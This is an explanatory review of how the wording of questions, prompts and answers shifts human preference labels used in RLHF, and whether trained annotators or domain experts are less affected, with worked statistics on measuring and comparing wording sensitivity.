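# Do expert annotators give preference labels that depend less on wording?

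## What is a preference label, and how can wording change it?

A preference label is a recorded human judgment that one answer from a language model is better than another, or a score from which developers derive such a judgment. Companies that build language models collect many of these labels and train their models on them, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first round of training, a model only continues text in the style of the documents it learned from. Training on the labels shifts it towards answers that people find helpful, true and harmless, or at least towards the answers they pick when asked to choose.

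An annotator may choose a different response when the question is worded slightly differently or the same advice is written more confidently. One obvious remedy is to hire better annotators, either people with practice in the labelling task or people who know the subject. There is little direct evidence on whether this makes the labels depend less on wording.

### From a choice to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used these comparisons to train a second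 network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Some developers leave out the reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that methods such as direct preference optimization train the language model directly on the comparisons. The human judgments are of the same kind with or without a reward model, so the concern about wording applies in both cases.

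Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ, the logistic function, converts any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that an annotator will choose A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5.

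Training infers the scores from annotators' choices. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chooses A and about 1.31 if the annotator chooses B. The correction to the gap between the scores is nearly three times as strong when the annotator chooses B. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best fit the choices people made.

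A preference label doesn't record why the annotator chose an answer. An annotator who picks A because it is accurate and one who picks A because it sounds confident contribute the same data point. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say this procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. They think this is a fair approximation when one answer is plainly better, but they doubt it for unfamiliar or value-laden judgments, where people may form a preference on the spot from whatever the question draws attention to. Close calls are common enough for this to matter. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

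### Three places where wording enters

The first is **the question and its instructions**. Coyne lists questions that a developer might ask an annotator about the same output, including "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" An annotator could reasonably answer these differently. Instructions also differ between projects. OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed labelling instructions, while Anthropic's, in work Coyne discusses from the same year, mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Instructions can also change within a project. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluations.

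In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) varied only the question they asked participants. The participants learned the scoring rules of a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, then compared pairs of paths. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The "immediate outcomes" wording produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the path that collected more points. The "decision-making" wording also shifted choices in the intended direction, but not significantly. The study shows that the wording of the question can affect preference labels, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect for language models because each group had only nine people and they compared paths on a grid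 rather than written answers.

The wording of **the prompt or item judged** can also change the label. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. In their most striking case, one annotator rated two requests about a nuclear reactor. The first asked how to override the boron controls and raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, and the second asked how to get the most power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The annotator gave the first 100 and the second 0. Both requests involve defeating the safety systems, so the difference in content doesn't seem to justify ratings at opposite ends of the scale, although getting the most power out of a reactor does sound more like an ordinary engineering aim.

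The remaining place is **the manner of the answers**: their tone, length, vocabulary and degree of confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers, who never saw the instruction, then marked errors in the answers. The researchers also marked 300 of the examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates, though they concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Compared with those labels, the crowdworkers missed factual errors in general and missed more of them when the answer was assertive.

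Where the wording appears affects what a reward model learns. The model receives the prompt and the answer, but normally not the question that the annotator was answering. It can therefore learn to give higher scores to answers with a confident tone, which it can detect. When the question is missing from its input, the model can't separate the effect of odd phrasing in that question from the annotator's preference, so its scores reflect both.

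### Framing effects, order effects and pragmatic cues

In psychology, a framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts or options in different words. The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease "expected to kill 600 people", and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group read descriptions of the outcomes as lives saved, and another read descriptions of them as deaths.

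| | "Saved" version (152 people) | "Die" version (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain option | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | "400 people will die": 22% chose it |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving no one: 28% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% chose it |

If 600 people are at risk and 200 survive, 400 die, so the certain options in the two versions are the same. The gambles are also the same, and every option has the same expected number of survivors. Yet most people chose the certain option in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when the change looks like a gain, as with "saved", and to accept it when the change looks like a loss, as with "die".

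They add in one sentence, without giving figures, that they saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. The doubt about expertise therefore dates from the original example, and researchers have since given the disease problem to professional philosophers as well.

An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the order in which items appear. In the simplest case for preference labels, an annotator favours whichever answer comes first, so swapping the answers changes the label. Order is not a matter of wording, but it belongs with framing because both could influence the label independently of the quality of the answers.

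A pragmatic cue is a feature of wording from which people infer something beyond the literal content. Confidence is the most important cue for judging answers, and readers draw inferences from it without noticing. Hosking and colleagues based part of their list of errors on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is that speakers should assert only what they have adequate evidence for. If people generally follow that maxim, a flat assertion is a sign that the speaker knows, and a "probably" is a sign that the speaker is less sure.

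### When following the wording is reasonable

A preference label can depend on wording without being biased, because wording can carry information. Suppose one answer to a medical question is that a rash is an allergic reaction, and another is that it probably is, though an infection could look the same. If the description of the rash leaves both possibilities open, the hedged answer is more accurate, and an annotator who prefers it has labelled correctly.

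A cue such as tone can mislead annotators when it no longer reflects what it normally does. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a hidden instruction set the tone of the answers regardless of what the model knew. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers produced without any instruction about tone. By the researchers' own labels, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex vocabulary would have been a useful cue, since the researchers' labels showed that more complex answers were less likely to contain factual errors, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly varied with complexity.

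A label can also properly change when the question changes. Someone who picks one path for its "immediate outcomes" and another for its "decision-making" has answered two questions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose those phrases so that people would judge by different standards. Even the two versions of the disease problem can be read as describing different outcomes. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200, and she could then choose differently in the two versions without contradicting herself. Tversky and Kahneman regard the versions as effectively identical, though, and most readers probably do too once they see them side by side.

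Taste also affects preference labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. Length and caution are part of what makes an answer good for a particular person, so an annotator who responds to them may be doing the job correctly.

Wording sensitivity should be defined narrowly, as how much a person's or group's labels change when the wording changes but the relevant content does not. In practice, it is hard to change only the wording. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound uncertain, the instruction changed the substance of some answers as well as their tone. The share marked as refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers had to set the refusals aside before they could compare the rest.

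### Two kinds of expertise

An "expert annotator" can be someone who is good at labelling or someone who knows the subject, and the two skills are largely unrelated. Trained annotators have had instruction, screening or practice in labelling, regardless of their knowledge of the subject. A domain expert, such as a doctor judging medical advice, has professional knowledge of the subject but may never have labelled anything before. Both are compared with crowd raters, who are recruited through online platforms without subject qualifications or lengthy preparation.

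OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors were trained annotators. They passed a screening test, went through onboarding, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful output, but not for professional knowledge of medicine or law. It also selected them partly for agreement with its researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. Coyne calls the role of such annotators "extension", meaning that they apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. Domain experts fit Coyne's "evidence" role, in which the annotator supplies information that the designers lack.

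Training in the labeling task and domain knowledge might each reduce wording sensitivity. Training teaches annotators what the question means. Annotators who have worked through examples of what counts as "helpful", and know that an answer isn't better just because it is longer, have less need to guess from the question's phrasing or rely on first impressions. Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, a review of annotators' cognitive biases, warn that instructions can themselves prime annotators, and recommend training sessions followed by discussions in which annotators compare their interpretations. Domain knowledge lets annotators check claims directly, so a cardiologist who knows the right dose doesn't have to judge from an answer's tone whether its dose is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists expert labels among the remedies for what it calls confidence bias, in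 which people prefer a fluent wrong answer.

Both conjectures are sensible, but either could be wrong. If the designers favor confident prose, training that rewards agreement with them will pass on that bias. A domain expert with two minutes for each comparison may not check anything, and may prefer answers that sound like a colleague's. Being less affected by the wording of the answers also doesn't imply being less affected by the wording of the instructions, or the reverse. An annotator who knows cardiology can still misjudge whether "better" means safer or more useful, and one who understands the instructions perfectly can still miss that a confidently stated dose is wrong.

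Proposals for better annotation often combine training annotators with changing the instructions they receive. Hosking and colleagues, for example, suggest precise instructions, multiple examples and "training a knowledgeable group of annotators". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained some participants to judge paths by a particular standard, and the training clearly changed their choices. But they also changed the question those participants were asked, so the experiment cannot show whether trained people's choices would have stayed the same if only the question had changed.

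The first question is whether trained annotators or domain experts are less affected by wording than crowd raters. Few studies vary both wording and expertise on real preference labels, so a second question is whether research on expert intuition in philosophy, medicine and other fields predicts anything about the data that reward models learn from. Both answers depend on a third question, which is how to measure each group's sensitivity to wording and compare the groups fairly.

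## How is sensitivity to wording measured and compared between groups?

Researchers have no standard test for wording sensitivity. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2021), Draws, Rieger and colleagues listed twelve biases that can affect crowd raters. They knew of no standard way to assess any of them, so they advised developers to choose a criterion for each task.

Labels also move for reasons other than wording. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write a label as a true value plus three kinds of error:

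label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true value for item j, and β_j is the error that the item's difficulty or ambiguity causes for all annotators. ρ_i is annotator i's stable tendency, such as a habit of marking harshly, and σ_ijt is whatever varies from one occasion t to the next, such as tiredness. Wording sensitivity would be a further term measuring how much annotator i's label shifts when the wording changes. It is easily confused with σ because both lead a person to give different answers to what looks like the same question.

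### One wording per person, or both

The simplest experiment randomly assigns each annotator to one wording. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Annotation Sensitivity* to compare five versions of a task in which 917 crowd raters marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The versions differed in layout and sequence rather than wording, but the logic is the same. Because assignment was random, the groups should otherwise have been alike, and the researchers found no meaningful demographic imbalance between them. The share of tweets marked offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59% across the versions.

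Participants in such an experiment see only one version, so they can't work out what the researchers changed. But the result is an average, which doesn't change if a new wording pushes half the group towards answer A and the other half equally towards B. Something like this may have happened in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, where two requests about finding software vulnerabilities had average ratings only a point apart, although 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

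Showing both wordings to the same person reveals these individual changes. Ghafouri and colleagues define an annotator's framing consistency as a proportion:

framing consistency = pairs of equivalent wordings given the same answer / pairs of equivalent wordings judged

One suggestion is to count two ratings on a 0–100 scale as the same if they are within, say, 15 points of each other. When each person rates both wordings, they serve as their own comparison, which removes ρ and reduces the number of people needed. But people who recognise the second version may repeat their first answer to be consistent, and the study will then understate their sensitivity. Researchers can put other items between the two versions and randomise which wording comes first. If experts are better at recognising the same case in different words, this design will make them look less sensitive to wording than they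 are.

Annotators may also change their answers for reasons other than the wording. Suppose an annotator changes 20% of her answers when the wording changes and 15% when she sees the same items again with the same wording. Most of the changes that followed the rewording would probably have happened anyway. So a study that shows people both wordings should also repeat some items unchanged, to measure what Ghafouri and colleagues call temporal consistency. The direction of the changes helps identify a wording effect too, because such an effect usually favours one side, while random changes go both ways.

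The framework has two more checks. Order consistency is the share of answer pairs on which an annotator chooses the same answer after the two swap places. Cross-item consistency is the correlation between an annotator's ratings of different items that involve the same value, such as privacy, and it shows whether the annotator has a coherent position. An annotator could pass all four checks while misunderstanding the task, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

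### Repeated items and swapped positions

Repeating an item gives an estimate of ordinary inconsistency, but probably an underestimate. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that a single expert annotator of medieval Latin documents gave words the same part-of-speech label 99.3% of the time when a phrase came up again weeks or months later. The paper treats this as an upper limit on consistency, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label the same way. Experts aren't always this consistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but named the segments' functions differently.

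Researchers need to have annotators make the judgment again, because asking them to confirm their earlier choices doesn't provide the same information. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators did not detect that their preferences had been swapped.

Swapping the positions of two answers tests for an order effect. *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* (2022) gives two reasons to randomise position. Participants who always see the new method on the right may guess that it is new and favour it, or they may fall into the habit of clicking on the right. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) found a clear order effect when people chose from six descriptions in random order: they picked the first 25.2% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. The study couldn't distinguish people who read only the first description from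 people who stopped at the first one that roughly fitted.

When annotators rate how strongly they prefer one answer, two ratings, one in each order, are enough to separate the effect of content from the effect of order. Let s(A,B) be the strength of preference for A over B when A is shown first, and s(B,A) the strength of preference for B over A when B is shown first.

content part = ½[s(A,B) − s(B,A)]

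order part = ½[s(A,B) + s(B,A)]

On a scale where positive scores favor the response shown first, an annotator who gives +3 when A comes first and −1 when B does prefers A both times. Her scores split into a content part of 2 and an order part of 1. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used this split on an automated evaluator and found that the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. The same arithmetic works for people.

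For plain choices between two answers, the order effect becomes an extra term in the Bradley–Terry model, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces to Davidson and Beaver in 1977:

log odds of choosing the first answer = r_first − r_second + δ

The log odds of choosing an answer are the logarithm of a ratio, the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it. A positive δ means people lean towards the answer shown first. A group's δ can be near zero if its members have strong but opposite habits. The equation can include a wording effect in the same way, as the amount one wording adds to the log odds of choosing A.

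### Reading sensitivity off existing labels

Most preference datasets contain no experiment, so researchers look for features of answers that go with being chosen. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did this with more than 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a score for each language model and a term for each difference in style:

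log odds of choosing A = score of A's model − score of B's model + Σ γ_f × (difference in feature f)

The sum runs over features such as length, bold text and variety of vocabulary, and γ_f measures how strongly feature f is associated with winning. The estimates depend heavily on which features are in the model. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only feature, 19% when the model included other formatting, and 11% when it also included length and language. Longer answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the regression can't cleanly separate how each feature relates to winning.

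Holding quality fixed is harder, because each language model's score accounts only for its average quality, and one of its answers may still be much better than another. A longer answer may win because it is more complete. In that case, controlling for length removes some of the real difference in quality, but leaving length out attributes some of that difference to formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore present their results as associations rather than causal effects.

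An experiment can set the quality of the texts in advance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, so their definition of quality didn't come from the lawyers whose judgments they were studying. For wording, the equivalent would be to write a confident and a hedged version of the same answer, with the same facts and reasoning, and randomly assign annotators to versions. Hosking and colleagues came fairly close with their hidden instructions about tone. They also had separate groups score overall quality, mark errors and rate assertiveness, so that no annotator's impression of the tone could affect their own error marks. But their comparison of crowdworkers with researchers can't show which group tone affected more, because it used the researchers' labels as the standard and so couldn't detect any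 effect of tone on the researchers.

### Why agreement doesn't measure sensitivity

Developers often judge labels by how well annotators agree. Krippendorff's alpha, a common statistic for agreement, doesn't measure sensitivity to wording, even when it is calculated correctly. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, discusses how uneven label frequencies and missing data affect them.

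Suppose ten annotators all prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. When the confident answer is reworded to be hedged and the hedged one to be confident, all ten switch to the other answer. They agree perfectly both times because they all follow the same cue, even though every label has changed.

Annotators can also disagree with one another even when each is consistent over time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of answers were on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. But when annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point.

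Yang and colleagues also warn that raters in expert evaluation may converge on surface cues that have little to do with quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might also shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, but agreement checks would miss such a shift. Experts' shared professional education may give them shared ideas of how a competent answer sounds, as well as shared knowledge. If doctors agree with one another more than crowd raters do, they could still be just as sensitive to wording, or more so.

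Agreement is more relevant when researchers calculate it between wordings instead of between people. Kern and colleagues took the most common label for each tweet in each version of their task and compared the versions. For hate speech, alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. But different people labelled each version, with only three labels per tweet, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even if everyone had seen the same version. Comparing two groups given the same version would show how much.

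### Testing whether one group is more sensitive

To show that experts are less sensitive to wording than crowd raters, a study needs to test for an interaction, that is, whether wording affected one group more than the other. A significant effect in crowd raters and a non-significant one in experts is not enough. The non-significant result means that the experts' data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with an effect as large as the crowd raters'. This is more likely when the expert sample is smaller, as it usually is.

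In a logistic regression, the test looks like this:

log odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁W + b₂E + b₃(W × E)

W is 1 for the first wording and 0 for the second, and E is 1 for experts and 0 for crowd raters. Changing from the second wording to the first shifts crowd raters' labels by b₁ and experts' labels by b₁ + b₃, so b₃ is the difference in sensitivity between the groups.

Here is an invented example, with 200 independent judgments in each of the four cells.

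| Invented data | Choose A, wording 1 | Choose A, wording 2 | Shift in log odds | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | 70% | 50% | 0.85 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Experts | 60% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Difference | | | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

For crowd raters the log odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 under the first wording and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 under the second, so the shift is 0.85. The experts' shift is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Each cell contributes 1/(np(1 − p)) to the variance of the difference, where n is the number of judgments and p the proportion choosing A:

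standard error = √(1/42 + 1/50 + 1/48 + 1/50) ≈ 0.29

The crowd raters' shift is twice the experts', but the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 1.01, which includes both no difference and a very large one.

Both groups' shifts are significant in this example, though the experts' shift is only just significant. If one expert had chosen B instead of A under the first wording, the experts' p-value would have risen to 0.057. Someone could then mistakenly report that wording affects crowd raters but not experts, even though the estimated difference in sensitivity would have changed only from 0.44 to 0.46.

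To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% level, the study would need about 680 judgments per cell:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/0.21 + 1/0.25 + 1/0.24 + 1/0.25) / 0.44² ≈ 680

With 200 per cell, the chance is about one in three. The larger study needs about 1,360 expert judgments, which is a lot but feasible. Yang and colleagues collected 1,530 pairwise preferences and a similar number of scores against marking criteria from practising lawyers, whose time they valued at about $48,500.

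Even 680 judgments may be too few, because one person's judgments are not independent. For example, someone who prefers long answers will prefer them in many comparisons. If each person sees one wording and makes m judgments, and any two of those judgments have correlation ρ (not the ρ_i of the error model), the effective sample size is roughly the total number of judgments divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten experts who make 20 judgments each, with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 69 independent judgments. If that held in every cell, the standard error in the example would rise from 0.29 to about 0.50.

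Kern and colleagues allowed for this clustering in their tests. Zilinskas and colleagues could not account for repeat voters, so their intervals may be too narrow. When everyone judges both wordings, a person's stable preference for A cancels out, but the analysis still has to allow for differences in how much the wording affects each person. It also needs enough different items, or it will measure how people respond to one particular pair of answers.

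The comparison also depends on whether the effect of wording is measured in percentage points or log odds. A shift of 0.41 in log odds takes a group from choosing A 50% of the time to 60%, but takes a group already at 90% only to about 93%. Experts who clearly see that A is better might therefore change few labels even if the wording shifts their log odds as much as anyone else's. The number of changed labels is what matters to someone buying labels, but log odds are more informative about whether expertise removes the bias, so a good study would report both.

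Researchers also cannot test for an interaction by comparing results from separate studies, because both groups need to judge the same pairs. *MedArena* (2026) fitted a similar style regression to clinicians' preferences, but its estimates are not comparable with those from the French public. The two groups judged different answers to different questions, and the studies measured style differences in different units.

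### When are two wordings equivalent?

All these designs except the regression assume that the researchers changed the wording without changing the relevant content. Software can find similar texts but can't establish that their relevant content is the same. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar requests with a program that represents sentences as lists of numbers, and judged only three of the seven pairs it found to be equivalent. One of the other pairs asked how to win children's trust online, with children under 12 in one version and teenagers of 14 to 16 in the other. It is sensible to rate the first as more harmful because of that difference in content.

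The researchers acknowledge that their own judgment of equivalence can also be questioned. They treated a question about the degrees that Goldman Sachs executives commonly hold as equivalent to one about where its chief executive went to college. Whether two questions are equivalent depends on what the annotator has to judge. Both of these ask for harmless public information, so the pair is acceptable for harm ratings, but it would be useless for judging whether an answer is correct.

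Whether two wordings mean the same thing may also depend on who is judging. In the two nuclear reactor requests, a lay person may see two descriptions of the same sabotage, while a reactor engineer may see a real difference between raising reactivity quickly and maximising power. If the engineer's ratings differ, the study will count her knowledge as wording sensitivity. Both lay people and experts should therefore check the pairs before the study, without knowing which result the researchers expect. For answers, they should list the claims in each version and check that both versions make the same claims with the same certainty. At the end, participants can see the two versions side by side and say whether they meant to treat them differently.

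A study also needs some pairs in which the content changes, because low sensitivity to wording is only good in annotators who respond to things that matter, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. An annotator who clicks at random or gives everything a 50 has no sensitivity to wording. If some members of a group click at random, the group's measured wording effect will be pulled towards zero.

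### Experts differ from crowd raters in more than expertise

Researchers can randomly assign wording but not expertise, so experts and crowd raters may also differ in other ways that affect their sensitivity to wording. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) note in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course on survey methods, that crowd raters tend to be younger and more educated than the general population and to have lower incomes. Domain experts are scarce and expensive. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour, and people paid or respected that much may read more carefully. If those lawyers prove less sensitive to wording than crowd raters, the reason could be their legal knowledge, their general education or the extra attention.

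Working conditions can also differ between the groups. In Beck (2025), *Improving Annotation Quality*, labels depended on the annotator's first language and the screen layout, and annotators became slightly less likely to mark statements as hateful or offensive as the session went on. If experts judge 20 pairs and crowd raters judge 200, the comparison also reflects fatigue. Giving both groups the same instructions, screens, time limits and number of items removes these differences. Equal pay is harder to arrange, since a rate that attracts doctors would be unusually high for crowd work.

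Training in the labelling task is easier to study because researchers can assign it at random. They can recruit one pool of crowd raters, train a randomly chosen half, and test both halves on the same pairs of wordings. If they tested only the trained raters, before and after training, they couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of growing familiarity with the task.

A better test of domain knowledge might have doctors and lawyers each judge medical and legal answers in both wordings. If subject knowledge makes people less sensitive to wording, doctors should be less sensitive on the medical answers relative to the legal ones, and lawyers should show the reverse. General education and pay can't easily explain that pattern, because each person's education and pay are the same for both subjects. The study would need many more expert judgments than the invented example, since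 it tests a difference between two differences in sensitivity.

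## How far do ordinary annotators' labels move when only the wording changes?

The most direct evidence comes from ratings of how harmful a request is, rather than choices between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated requests to an AI system, and found three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. The average rating differed by 15 points between the two wordings of a request about a nuclear reactor, but hardly differed within the other two pairs.

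### Three requests in two wordings

A single researcher decided which of the seven similar pairs were equivalent, and chose three. In 281 cases, the same person rated both versions of one of these three pairs. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

The last figure averages over very different pairs. The two questions about Goldman Sachs executives are so plainly harmless that almost everyone rated both near zero, and only 5% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. On the reactor and software pairs combined, 23% did.

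The four pairs that the researcher judged not equivalent give a sense of scale, because their content changed as well.

| Request | What changed | Average, version 1 | Average, version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding reactor safety systems | Wording | 79.6 | 64.7 | −14.9 |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | Wording | 48.2 | 49.3 | +1.1 |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Wording | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
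| Winning children's trust online | Version 2 concerns older children | 85.9 | 79.5 | −6.3 |
| A story about cruelty to a cat | Version 2 is more graphic | 68.2 | 74.2 | +5.9 |
| Objects people use for self-injury | Version 2 drops the stated safety purpose | 63.1 | 68.4 | +5.3 |
| Records of pupils at a school | Version 2 asks for more personal details | 28.4 | 51.1 | +22.7 |

Rewording the reactor request moved the average rating more than three of the four content changes did. The request about children is a slightly unfair comparison, because its ratings were already near the top of the scale. Still, it is worrying if a choice between two technical descriptions matters more to annotators than whether a story dwells on an animal's injuries.

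The reactor result is unlikely to be due to chance. Ninety-one people rated both versions, and even if their individual changes had a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of the average change would be only about 4. A bigger concern is that the two requests may not be equivalent. If one is more dangerous than the other, some of the 15-point change reflects content rather than wording.

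### How much would the ratings have changed anyway?

Large individual swings are a poor sign of a wording effect. On the software pair, 22% of people's ratings moved by more than 30 points, compared with 24% on the reactor pair, although only the reactor pair's average changed. Some people may be more suspicious of a "security researcher" and others of someone "studying penetration testing", but ordinary inconsistency would produce the same pattern. The data can't separate the two explanations because nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice.

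In PRISM, the second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used, people scored language models' replies in conversation, and occasionally the same person scored the same reply more than once, with no change in wording. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello". Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, at both 89 and 15.

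There were 44 such cases, with an average gap of 35 points. The researchers classed 25 of them as non-attitudes, the survey researchers' term for answers from people who have no real opinion. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, where a person judges by whichever consideration happens to be on their mind. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a model's noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. The researchers classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, but this result is weaker than it looks because the type of content was one of the things they considered when classifying each case.

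These repeats don't supply the missing baseline, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for score differences of at least 15 points and don't report how many exact repeats had stable scores. They do report that the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 near-duplicates (20%). Of those 136, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of the 135 also had identical replies. In the other 70, the person may have liked one reply better.

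They also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56% of the pairs with similar prompts. They seem to have matched prompts without requiring the replies to match, so many of those conflicts probably reflect sensible judgments that one reply was better than the other.

The 15-point threshold is also a problem. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the changes in an annotator's scores. If those changes were roughly bell-shaped around zero, about a third of them would exceed one standard deviation, whatever its size. Even very careful annotators will therefore often count as inconsistent under a threshold set this way. The team's results hold up at thresholds of 10 and 20 points, but that doesn't solve the problem. A better threshold would be based on how much people's ratings vary when they see the same item twice, and the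 team recommends something close to this for future projects.

They also ran their own small survey, in which fifteen people rated how harmful two pairs of reworded requests were, along with some replies adapted from PRISM. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025). Two participants (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more on equivalent content.

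These figures are hard to reconcile. The average shifted by 17.7 points, but only two of the fifteen people moved by 15 or more, so those two must have moved very far, or the other thirteen must have stopped just short of 15, or some of each. Ghafouri and colleagues say the survey was not a controlled experiment, and it deserves little weight beyond the fact that one pair moved in the expected way.

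### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the labels?

The same paper's abstract also reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure doesn't measure the effect of wording, because the filter is unrelated to wording.

The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

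inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of the same annotator's ratings drawn at random

They read a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But some requests within a theme are worse than others. Suppose an annotator rates five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from a harmless question to a plan for stalking someone. If her other ratings are just as spread out, her ratio is about 1. An annotator who gives all five an 80 has a ratio of 0. By this measure, the second annotator's preferences are more valid, although the first may have read the requests more carefully.

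Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators with below-average ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and that the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency. That may be true, but annotators who treat every request on an alarming theme as harmful would have both a low ratio and a high average, which alone could produce a negative correlation.

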